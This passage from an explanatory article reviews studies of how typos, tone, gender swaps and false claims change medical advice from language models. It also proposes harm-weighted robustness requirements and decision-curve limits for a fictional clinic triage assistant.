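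| Change | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Rewording | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Typos and other noise | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| Irrelevant details | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Longer text | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

The two strongest models kept their places in every row, so general ability was again a good predictor. Of the two weaker models, typos badly affected phi4-mini but hardly affected gpt-4o-mini, and the reverse was true for irrelevant details and longer text. A clinic that chose between these two after testing only typos would have picked gpt-4o-mini, which could be the worse choice for patients who give long accounts full of irrelevant details before mentioning chest pain.

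Mild versions of a change didn't always predict the effect of severe ones either. Golsefid added conflicting instructions at five levels, from a gentle suggestion to a fake command from an administrator. The two strongest models stayed above 80% of their normal accuracy through the first four levels and fell below 80% at the fifth. Golsefid tested only four models, all old, which is too few to estimate a correlation.

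### Checking the link before relying on it

A tester who suspects a shared cause can use it to predict a failure where errors do serious harm. For the punctuation fault, they could take 50 descriptions of chest pain and change only the punctuation. If the advice changed, the hay fever failures would have led the tester to a more serious one. If the advice stayed the same, the assistant might still have the fault in a weaker form, but the tester would have less reason to keep studying hay fever.

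To use a test of harmless failures repeatedly, the developers need to know that better versions of the assistant score higher on it. They could score several versions on this test, the chest-pain test and ordinary messages, then check whether the harmless-failure scores predict the chest-pain results better than ordinary accuracy does. They should use more than four versions, because two unrelated tests would rank four versions in the same order one time in 24.

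After any fix, the developers should run the chest-pain test again, because training on one kind of change can make another worse. The test has to be fairly large to detect this. If a fix for typos doubled the error rate on chest pain from 2% to 4%, a test of 200 messages would show about four errors before the fix and eight after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 messages, it would show about 20 and 40, which is much less likely to be chance. The developers can save money by running the cheap test on every small update and the chest-pain test only before a release, but after a change in training method, the cheap test might no longer predict results on the chest-pain test.

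Kang and colleagues recommend using several types of change, each at a range of strengths. The weakest should leave accuracy close to normal, and the strongest should reduce it substantially or confuse people. Developers can also use one type of change only for testing, not training, as Yin and colleagues did with their corruptions. The talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* calls for methods that shrink the gap between the failures developers find and those they don't foresee, and that help to estimate its size. Failures on the type left out of training give a rough estimate, though probably a low one if the training included similar changes.

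When there is no time for these checks, it is still worth testing a few messages about chest pain after a strange answer to a harmless question. Good results on typos in harmless questions don't justify skipping the chest-pain test.

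## What perturbation experiments show about medical advice

An unnecessary blood test takes an hour of a patient's time, while missing a necessary one can delay treatment until it no longer works. Failing to recommend something the patient needs is an error of omission. Recommending something harmful, such as a drug the patient can't safely take, is an error of commission. Few experiments with typos and rewordings have measured both which of these errors these changes cause and how serious the errors are.

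### How often advice could do severe harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, graded errors in more detail than most. Their benchmark has 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. Physicians changed details such as ages and laboratory values so that nobody could identify the patients.

Eight language models generated good and bad options for managing each case. The researchers merged similar options, which left 4,249, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians independently rated every option from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings.

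| Rating | What the assistant should do | Harm if it does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Recommend it | Severe, by omission |
| 8 | Recommend it | Moderate, by omission |
| 7 | Recommend it | Mild, by omission |
| 4–6 | Either | None counted |
| 3 | Not recommend it | Mild, by commission |
| 2 | Not recommend it | Moderate, by commission |
| 1 | Not recommend it | Severe, by commission |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a slower infusion, with other drugs beforehand to prevent a second reaction.

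The mid-2026 version of the paper covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, which is worse than any of the systems. An earlier version of the paper tested 31 models and found potential for severe harm in at most 22.2% of cases, with omissions making up 76.6% of severe errors.

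Most severe errors are omissions, partly because the cases contain so many chances to make them. In the earlier version, omissions made up 63.9% of the severe errors made by a program that chose options at random. The automatic grader is also strict, and often counts an omission when an answer implies a follow-up visit without mentioning it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such a gap may do harm only if a doctor treats the answer as a complete plan. They present their rates as indicators for these cases, not as estimates of how often patients are harmed.

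The earlier version's results also depend on whether a tester counts severe errors or the cases that contain them. Its two worst models each made about 40 severe errors over the 100 cases, while a program that only reassured the patient made 29. But because a model could make several errors in the same case, even the worst model made severe errors in only about 22% of cases, compared with 29% for the reassuring program. If a patient can be severely harmed only once, the share of cases is the better measure.

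General ability predicted safety only moderately. In the earlier version, a safety score that gave more weight to severe errors correlated at 0.61 with results on a set of difficult science questions and at 0.64 with a ranking based on users' votes, which leaves about 60% of the variation in safety unexplained in each case. The newer version omits these figures.

Its main score is a weighted average of two qualities. Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's matched recommendations that the physicians considered appropriate, and recall, $R$, is the share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. The score is

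$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

with mild, moderate and severe harms weighted 1, 8 and 24 in both. The researchers chose these weights because small changes to them hardly affected the ranking of the models. Nobody judged that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones, so a clinic that wanted an expected cost would still have to supply its own figures.

### Ten more versions of every case

To test robustness, Wu and colleagues had a language model propose 20 changes to each case, such as an additional past illness. Specialists then picked ten that would change how the case looked but not what they would recommend, which produced 1,000 altered cases. Having specialists approve each change is a stronger check on meaning than the automatic checks described earlier. The results include models from 2026, which is rare among medical perturbation tests. But the cases are letters from one doctor to another,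 and a patient's account of the same illness would probably vary in other ways.

The researchers report how the worst score for a case changes as they include more versions of that case. This score would tend to fall even if the model received the identical case each time, because the model's answers vary. Their finding that the clinical search tools were more robust than the general models is more useful.

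Scores on different versions of the same case were closely related. The correlation between them, $\rho$, was between 0.5 and 0.85. For estimating average performance, 11 versions of each of 100 cases are therefore worth about as much as

$$\frac{1{,}100}{1+10\rho}$$

unrelated cases, which is between 116 and 183. At least half of the variation in scores was between cases rather than between versions. A system that did badly on one version of a case therefore tended to do badly on the others. For a better estimate of average harm, a tester with a fixed budget should usually add new cases before adding more versions of the old ones. The versions are still needed to find errors that depend on how someone describes the case.

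### Nine changes to patients' messages

The best-known experiment on patients' wording is *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), whose lead researcher also worked on *Sense and Sensitivity*, the triage study described earlier. The team used 61 questions from cancer patients and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. GPT-4 had written the patient summaries in the cancer set. The researchers excluded conditions that affect only one sex.

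The researchers altered each message in nine ways. They used Llama-3-8B, a small language model, to swap or remove the patient's gender, make the tone uncertain or make the language more colourful. Simple programs made the other changes, such as adding typos at 3% of positions in the text or putting everything in capitals.

Four models then answered the messages: GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a 20-billion-parameter medical model. Llama-3-8B read each answer and extracted advice on whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they should get a test or other resource. The researchers had clinicians' answers for 80% of the cancer questions and 60% of the Reddit posts.

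A model can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers ran the original messages more than once and subtracted the changes in answers between those runs. The table shows the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points averaged over the four models.

| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Changed to managing at home, against the clinicians' advice |
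|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column uses only cases with clinicians' answers, so its values can be higher than those in the column before it. The paper gives averages of 7.3, 4.6 and 4.1 for the three columns, but the plain averages of the nine rows are 7.7, 3.8 and 3.6.

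MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported these results as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage. In the paper's table, the increase of about 7 percentage points is for advice that changed in either direction. Changes towards managing at home increased by about 4 or 5 points. These are differences between two rates, not relative increases, so if 20% of answers would have changed anyway, an increase of 7 points would bring the total to 27%.

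### Why the direction of a change matters

Uncertain language ranked second among the alterations by how often it changed the advice, but eighth by how often the resulting advice wrongly kept a patient at home. Lower case ranked next to last on the first measure and third on the second. Typos changed the advice more often than lower case did, but caused fewer than half as many of these errors. The margins of error are wide enough that the exact order could easily differ in another sample, but the rate of changed answers was clearly a poor guide to the harm.

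Gourabathina and colleagues found that overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, even though the models wrongly withheld care more often. Both can be true if other errors became rarer. At the earlier costs of 99 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, 40 more missed emergencies and 40 fewer unnecessary visits would leave accuracy unchanged but raise the total cost by 3,920.

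The results for women and men show the same problem. When the question was whether to visit a clinic, most alterations changed the advice more often for women, and more women were wrongly told not to go. When the question was whether to manage at home, several alterations changed the advice more often for men, but women were still more likely to be wrongly told to manage at home. A fairness test that counted only changed answers would have made men appear worse off.

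With extra spaces in the text, the models made on average about 7% more errors for women than for men. MIT News gives this figure without mentioning the spaces, which makes it sound like a general result. The researchers also removed all signs of gender and asked each model to guess whether the patient was male or female. The advice still differed between patients the models guessed were women and those they guessed were men. Word choice or the kind of symptom may have influenced both the guess and the advice, so this doesn't prove that the guess caused the difference.

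### How realistic the alterations were

Some of the alterations resemble real messages more than others. Many people type in lower case, but fewer would write "gshould" for "should", an example from the paper produced by a program that put random letters in random places. Gourabathina and colleagues list their use of a model to write some of the alterations as a limitation, and plan to collect natural ones.

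Some of the changes to the messages may also have changed the right advice. One edit made a patient sound less certain by changing "I've developed a rash" to "I think I've developed a rash". A doctor might reasonably treat the second as weaker evidence of a reaction to the patient's cancer treatment. The clinicians answered only the original messages, so the study can't show whether they would have changed their advice too.

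The study counts wrongful reductions in care separately, which is a simple way to take harm into account, but it doesn't weight errors by how harmful they are. A patient with a cold who could have used an appointment counts the same as one with a heart attack. All four models are now out of date, and newer ones may respond quite differently. The researchers say they wanted to show that responses change, and they don't claim that a particular alteration will reliably push advice in a particular direction.

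A second experiment asked models to diagnose 1,333 medical cases, mostly from exam questions. The models received each case as a written description, as a conversation with one or several questions, or as a summary of a conversation. The alterations reduced accuracy by about seven points in every format. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points for the written descriptions and 7.6 for the longer conversations, which gives little support to the researchers' conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse. The change of task is a more likely explanation for the contrast with the first experiment.

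In this experiment, swapping a patient's gender may sometimes have changed the right answer. Lupus, for example, is much more common in women, so joint pain and a rash in an exam question may point to lupus more strongly if the patient is a woman.

### Medical students and models on the same cases

If doctors also change their advice when a message changes, a model that does so may be responding sensibly. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares how people and models respond to the same altered cases. The dataset has 800 texts made from 200 original cases. In the half that came from the cancer questions and Reddit posts, the researchers changed the patient's gender or the tone. They turned the other half, exam-style cases, into conversations between two AI agents and into summaries of those conversations.

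The human readers were 36 medical students. Three of them read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4, two Llama models and a larger version of Palmyra-Med answered the same three questions about managing at home, visiting a clinic and using medical resources.

The students recommended managing at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models, which hardly ever recommended it. The models recommended tests and other resources nearly every time. This is surprising because alterations in the earlier study made similar models advise managing at home more often. The answer format may explain the difference. In the earlier study, the models wrote a full answer to the patient and another model extracted the advice, while here they had to answer "yes" or "no". Tests of a triage assistant should ask for advice in the form that patients will see, since the format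 may affect the result more than typos do.

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the students. They base this on mutual information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about another. If $a$ is the answer to the original text and $b$ the answer to the altered one, it is

$$\sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

In this comparison, higher mutual information is taken as a sign of more stable decisions, but it also depends on how often each answer occurs. Suppose a model recommends managing at home for 2% of patients and never changes its answer. Its mutual information is about 0.10. If students recommend managing at home for 40% of patients and change their answer for 20%, theirs is about 0.18, so they look more stable than the model. The real models almost never recommended managing at home, so the comparison is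 weak evidence about stability on that question.

The results were reversed for conversations and summaries, where the students changed their advice about 20 percentage points more than the models did. After reading a summary, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and medical resources 20% less often, possibly because the summaries left out relevant symptoms. If so, the students may have been right to change their advice, and the models' steadiness could be the excessive invariance described earlier.

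The study can't settle this because it doesn't score answers as right or wrong. The students also agreed with each other less than the models did, and they had less experience than the doctors who would normally give such advice. The comparison does show that the alterations that affect a model can differ from those that affect a person. A hospital that has AI write summaries for its doctors should therefore test both the model and how the doctors respond to its summaries.

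### False claims and unnecessary details

False claims hurt performance more than changes in wording did in two quite different tests. In one, Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the altered lung cancer questions from GAPS, the benchmark described earlier. On questions that asked for a treatment decision, the model scored 0.62 out of 1 on the original versions, 0.60 with unnecessary details added and 0.33 with a misleading claim added.

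GAPS also grades answers by harm, from unhelpful to catastrophic, and a single catastrophic error fails the whole answer. On the original questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no catastrophic errors. Claude Opus 4 made them on 3.3% of the relevant criteria for simple factual questions and on 25% for questions where the evidence was incomplete. That 25% is roughly four errors, because there were only seven questions with incomplete evidence, with about 16 relevant criteria in total. The results for altered questions are overall scores, which don't show how much of the drop in scores came from dangerous advice and how much from incomplete answers.

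*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* compared how false claims and everyday wording affected four small models. The researchers took 100 items from each of three datasets: questions about medical research, medical exam questions, and tweets that the model had to classify by attitude to COVID-19 vaccines. In one version, they put a false health claim before the item and said that evidence did not support the claim. In the other, they replaced medical terms with everyday ones.

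| Model | Original accuracy | With a false claim | With everyday terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 45.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0% | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% |

On average, false claims reduced accuracy by 7.2 points and everyday terms by 1.4, but the effects differed greatly between tasks. With false claims, Qwen2.5 lost 19 points on vaccine tweets but gained two on exam questions. Each task had only 100 items, so the two-point gain represents two answers and is probably due to chance.

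Neither alteration was very close to what a patient would write. A program chose the false claims by matching words, and it put a claim about intensive care before a question about survival after lung cancer surgery. Patients are more likely to mention a false belief about their own symptoms. The program also substituted everyday terms from a standard vocabulary, one at a time. In one exam question, it changed the names of blood tests, and two of the four models then picked the wrong answer. Patients who use everyday words usually describe what they feel and leave out test names.

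The study counts all errors equally, and many of its items have little to do with advice. Misreading a tweet about vaccines harms nobody directly. For the triage assistant, a better test would add a false reassurance to a message about chest pain, such as "my brother says it can't be my heart because I'm only 45". The right advice would still be urgent care, so the new message could keep the original label. If the assistant accepted the brother's claim, the patient could die.

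*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a finding by Pan and colleagues that 94% of previously correct medical answers failed "dynamic" robustness tests. If those tests adapted each change to the model's responses, as the name suggests, they measured something close to the worst case, so the 94% doesn't show how often patients would encounter such failures.

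### Missing words and everyday language

Patients also leave things out. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of deleted words, typos and homophones (words that sound alike, such as "heal" and "heel"). They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older language model for medical text. In 270 comparisons with the unaltered text, performance improved in 38, fell by less than 5% in 113, fell by 5% to 50% in 104, and fell by more than half in the remaining 15.

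The researchers divided a smaller set of 72 comparisons by type of change, and all four of the most severe drops followed deletions. But a deletion can also limit what a reader could know from the text. One of the paper's examples removes "icterus" from "scleral icterus", the yellowing of the eyes that accompanies jaundice, and "life" from "quality of life". After enough deletions, the best response may be to ask a question, as with the sore calf, rather than to give the original answer.

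Some of the improvements are just as hard to interpret. The models had to sort summaries of medical research by type of disease, and one summary described gallbladder cancer. Its label was "digestive system disease", but the model answered "neoplasm", which was reasonable because the term includes cancers. After the researchers garbled words such as "cancer", the model gave the expected answer, so it scored better because it had lost information.

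The alterations were often extreme. Typos affected 10% of the characters at the lightest level and 50% at the heaviest, and the program deleted up to half of the words. Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain a typo, but most of those searches probably contain only one or two. None of the tasks involved advising a patient, and the scores didn't reflect how much harm an error could cause. Stable performance at sorting research summaries is weak evidence that an assistant would recognize a heart attack described in a misspelled message.

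*CLINIC* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice medical questions written in everyday wording in many languages. Medical models performed about equally well in widely used languages and in those with little training data, which the researchers took as a sign that the models had adapted well to patients' language. But this comparison doesn't show whether everyday wording matters, because that would require comparing it with formal wording in the same language. The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier, since a model that has misunderstood a patient may still recognize the right answer in a list.

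### Scores for the worst answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, scores whole replies to health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. It also reports that language models generated most of the conversations and that GPT-4.1 graded the replies. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion adds or subtracts points. An answer can therefore partly make up for a serious omission by doing well on other criteria.

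According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than average performance. Models were also unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information, two of the abilities that matter most in answering an informal message about chest pain. This gap can't be compared directly with the results above, and it doesn't show how harmful the worst answers were. A low-scoring reply might have omitted the advice to call an ambulance, or only several less important details.

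*ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. An answer could still earn credit by meeting 20 criteria while omitting the one that mattered most. Grading each omission by its severity, as NOHARM does, tells us more about harm.

Fixed criteria can also detect omissions that a comparison of the main advice would miss, such as the missing ambulance warning in the earlier example. Most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so tests that compare only the main advice may miss many severe errors.

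### What doctors do with the answers

The harm also depends on what people do with an answer. In a randomized study for NOHARM, Wu and colleagues gave 101 doctors six cases each. The doctors could use the internet and medical references but no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything they liked for the last two. The researchers scored the 606 plans by the same criteria as the models' answers.

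Access to AI improved the doctors' plans significantly, but many doctors made little use of it. Those who consulted a model sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and their plans often left out appropriate actions that the model had recommended. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the model's alone, because each contained things the other lacked.

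A test of the model's answers can therefore overestimate or underestimate the harm to patients. A doctor may add a blood test that the model omitted, or ignore one that it recommended. The doctors in this study wrote their own messages to GPT-5.4, which makes their wording more realistic than typos added by a program. However, they started from a written case that already contained the important facts. A patient at home has to decide which facts to mention, and may leave out a recent flight if they don't know that it matters for a sore calf.

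## Setting a robustness requirement for medical advice

A robustness requirement sets a testable limit on the harm a system's errors may do when its inputs change. Developers of medical AI often publish too little for anyone to check whether their systems meet such a limit. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined more than 50 general-purpose models trained on biomedical data and found no robustness assessment for about 31% of them. The most common evidence of robustness, for about a third of the models, was similar performance on several datasets, which means little unless the reader knows how the datasets differ.

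Xian and colleagues propose that developers write a specification for each task, listing the situations that matter most in use. They adapted the idea from software testing, where engineers prioritize the most important tests. Their example, for a chatbot that handles over-the-counter medicine requests, covers drug interactions, dosage limits, missing patient information, typos and drugs that don't exist. The list is a good way to choose perturbations, but it has no numerical limits and doesn't grade failures by harm. If a chatbot failed on one drug interaction in 20 and one misspelled brand name in 20, the list wouldn't help a developer decide which result should delay a release.

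### The parts of a requirement

The table shows what a requirement has to settle, with entries for the triage assistant.

| Part | Triage assistant |
|---|---|
| Users and task | Adults write to a clinic. The assistant advises urgent care, a routine appointment or self-care, asks a question, or passes the message to a nurse |
| Expected perturbations | Typos, lower case, everyday words, an anxious or apologetic tone, irrelevant details, false reassurance from relatives |
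| What must stay the same | Urgent advice, whatever the spelling, tone or vocabulary |
| What may vary | The wording, length and order of answers to low-risk questions |
| What must change | The answer, when a dose changes from micrograms to milligrams or a "no" disappears from "no chest pain" |
| Limits | A separate limit for each severity of error, and for needless referrals |
| Summary | Worst of ten versions for emergencies, average for everything else |
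| Evidence | Real messages labelled by physicians, enough of them to support each limit, with a new test whenever the model changes |

The clinic's records are the best source of perturbations. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review, warns that test data can differ from routine clinical data in structure and completeness. A tester can read 1,000 past messages, count how many contain typos or leave out the patient's age, and build a test set with the same proportions.

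*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI (2025)* averages five stress tests into one robustness score for each model, which could hide a poor result on the one test that resembles an emergency.

### Limits for the triage assistant

In this fictional example, 2% of messages describe an emergency, 38% call for a routine appointment and 60% call for self-care. The clinic assigns a cost of 1 to a needless trip to urgent care and 99 to a missed emergency, the same ratio used earlier for the decision threshold. The last column shows the cost per message if the assistant only just meets each limit.

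| Outcome | Messages where it can occur | Cost each time | Limit | Highest cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency sent to a routine appointment or self-care | 2% | 99 | 1 in 500 | 0.004 |
| Patient who needs an appointment told to manage at home | 38% | 5 | 2% | 0.038 |
| Patient without an emergency sent to urgent care | 98% | 1 | 5% | 0.049 |
| Message passed to a nurse | 100% | 0.5 | 8% | 0.040 |
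| Question to the patient | 100% | 0.05 | 20% | 0.010 |

The total cost is 0.141 per message, compared with 0.5 if a nurse answered everything, so the assistant is worth using even if it only just meets every limit. A single limit on the total would be too weak, because an assistant that made no other errors could miss 7% of emergencies and still stay within 0.141.

A limit as strict as 1 in 500 protects patients if the clinic has underestimated the harm of a missed emergency. The average cost alone wouldn't justify it, since raising the limit to 1 in 50 would add only 0.036 per message. But the cost of 99 for a missed emergency is an estimate. If the harm were ten times as great, an assistant at the looser limit would cost 0.53 per message, more than the nurse, while one at the stricter limit would cost 0.18.

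To check this limit, testers need 1,500 emergency messages from different patients, and the assistant must handle all of them without a failure, as in the earlier chest-pain example. Testers make ten versions of each message, confirm that each version still calls for urgent care, and count the message as a failure if the assistant recommends less urgent care for any version. Finding that many emergencies takes about 75,000 ordinary messages. Three physicians, each spending two minutes on every original emergency message, would need 150 hours in total to label them. To have a 95% chance of passing, the assistant could fail on only about 1 in 29,000 emergencies. The clinic could make the test less harsh by allowing one failure among about 2,370 emergency messages.

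Testers check changes that must alter the answer by using pairs of messages, such as one about a patient who has taken 50 mcg of levothyroxine and one about a patient who has taken 50 mg. The assistant passes a pair only if it answers both messages correctly. Suppose 0.2% of all messages depend on such a detail and an error costs 99. Limiting the failure rate on these to 1 in 100 then keeps the expected cost below about 0.002 per message, and 300 pairs without a failure would support that limit.

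The requirement does not limit how much the wording of low-risk answers may vary. If a patient asks about hay fever twice and gets the same sound advice in different words, the difference is not an error.

### A film recommender

A service that recommends films needs a much weaker requirement. If someone types "somthing like alien but funy" and gets a dull suggestion, they can ignore it. The service might require that typos reduce the share of suggestions people watch by no more than a tenth on average. It could measure this on live users without expert labels, and a bad suggestion would waste only a few seconds of their time. Suggesting different films for different wordings may even be an advantage.

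Even this service might need a strict limit for searches from children's accounts, where a typo shouldn't bring up a film for adults. Some small changes in wording should change the results, since a request for "nothing violent" needs a different list from a request for "something violent".

### Over-referral and the exchange rate

An assistant that sent everyone to urgent care, whether or not their messages had typos, would pass any test that counted only missed emergencies. But its error cost would be 0.98 per message, and it would send 100% of patients without an emergency to urgent care, when the limit is 5%. Testers should check this limit on perturbed messages too, because unusual wording may make the assistant overcautious.

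The limits depend on how many needless visits are as bad as one missed emergency. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a way to make this ratio explicit, starting from the decision threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. The threshold is then a 10% risk of such a cancer, so for that doctor missing one is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

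For $n$ patients and a threshold $t$, with $TP$ patients correctly selected for action and $FP$ selected needlessly, the net benefit is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The factor $t/(1-t)$ converts needless actions into the same unit as correct ones. At a threshold of 1%, it is 1/99. Among 100,000 messages with 2,000 emergencies, an assistant at the limits above would send 1,996 emergencies and 4,900 other patients to urgent care. Its net benefit is

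$$0.01996 - \frac{0.049}{99} \approx 0.0195.$$

This is as good as finding 19.5 emergencies in every 1,000 messages with no needless visits. No system could achieve more than 20. Sending everyone to urgent care has a net benefit of 10.1 per 1,000 messages, and sending nobody has a net benefit of zero.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, because doctors and patients disagree about the exchange rate. The table gives net benefit at three rates. The last column shows the result if hurried wording made the assistant miss 10% of emergencies. All figures are per 1,000 messages.

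| Needless visits as bad as one missed emergency | Threshold | Send everyone | Assistant that misses 0.2% | Assistant that misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | −88.9 | 14.5 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1% | 10.1 | 19.5 | 17.5 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 19.0 | 19.9 | 18.0 |

At the highest exchange rate, hurried patients would be better off if the clinic sent everyone to urgent care, as long as urgent care could handle them all. A clinic could therefore also require the assistant's net benefit on perturbed messages to exceed that of both sending everyone and sending nobody, at every exchange rate its doctors consider reasonable. The table keeps the assistant's advice fixed, but the advice of a model that gives probabilities would also change with the threshold.

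The range of reasonable rates depends on the decision. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses thresholds of 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert or for further tests. These thresholds imply that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation at 5%, and about 2.3 times as bad at 30%.

The triage assistant also gives more than two kinds of advice. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (Quintana, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to outcomes with several levels and applies it to models that predict how dehydrated a patient is. It splits the levels into two groups at each possible cutoff, calculates a score based on net benefit for each split, and averages the scores with weights for clinical importance. The triage assistant would need two splits,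 one between urgent care and everything else, and one between any visit and self-care.

### Questions, refusals and referrals

Passing a message to a nurse takes time the nurse could spend on someone else. If $p$ is the probability of an emergency and we ignore routine appointments, the expected cost is $1-p$ for urgent care and $99p$ for self-care, as before. Passing the message to a nurse who never makes mistakes has a cost of 0.5, and is the best choice when $p$ is between about 0.5% and 50%.

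This changes if the nurse is slow to answer. Suppose a reply takes two hours and the delay adds a cost of 20 in an emergency. The expected cost of using the nurse rises to $0.5+20p$, and the nurse is the best choice only when $p$ is between about 0.6% and 2.4%. Above 2.4%, the assistant should send the patient to urgent care at once. An assistant that passed every worrying message to the nurse might therefore look cautious in a test but harm patients by delaying their care.

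Questions are much less burdensome. Vickers and colleagues describe a way to account for the burden of an extra step, which they call test harm. A clinician decides how many patients they would put through a perfect test to find one case, and subtracts the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. If the harm of a question is 0.05 and the harm of a missed emergency is 99, the number is 1,980. Asking every patient one question would reduce the net benefit by about 0.5 per 1,000 messages. It would be worthwhile if the answers revealed more than one additional emergency in 2,000 messages.

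Testers should count a question from the assistant as a correct response when physicians agree that the missing detail could change the advice, such as whether a patient with a sore calf has recently been on a flight. If a patient has already described crushing chest pain, the assistant should advise urgent care before it asks anything.

Xian and colleagues' pharmacy chatbot may refuse to help when a patient won't give enough information, and should refuse requests for prescription drugs. A refusal can be right, but a patient who gets no advice in an emergency may stay at home, which does the same harm as bad advice. The requirement should count a refusal without advice as a missed emergency when the message describes an emergency. Otherwise a developer could meet the strictest limit by making the assistant refuse any message with a typo.

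### When a human check lowers the requirement

If a clinician reviews every answer before the patient sees it, the assistant can make more errors without doing more harm. Let $h$ be the share of the assistant's missed emergencies that the reviewer catches. To keep missed emergencies below 1 in 500 overall, the assistant's own rate must be below

$$\frac{1}{500\,(1-h)}.$$

| Share of missed emergencies the reviewer catches | Limit for the assistant |
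|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500 |
| 35% | 1 in 325 |
| 65% | 1 in 175 |
| 92% | 1 in 40 |

These shares roughly match the results in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, saw an AI system's answers with citations, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

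When physicians were initially right and the system was wrong, they resisted its advice 65% of the time. They resisted in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. The physicians also committed to an answer before seeing the system's. A busy reviewer may skip this step and so catch fewer errors.

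*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a worse result from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and then wrong for 12 of the next 40. Few clinics would use a system that was wrong so often. *AI Consilium (2026)* cites another experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't solve the problem.

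Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation (2026)* reports a randomized trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings. In 32 readings, the reader became less accurate after seeing the model's output, and 12 of these met a strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error. If all 12 came from the 120 wrong predictions, about one in ten of the model's errors misled the reader. *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, another pathology study, found uncritical acceptance of AI advice in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. It did seem to make the errors more severe.

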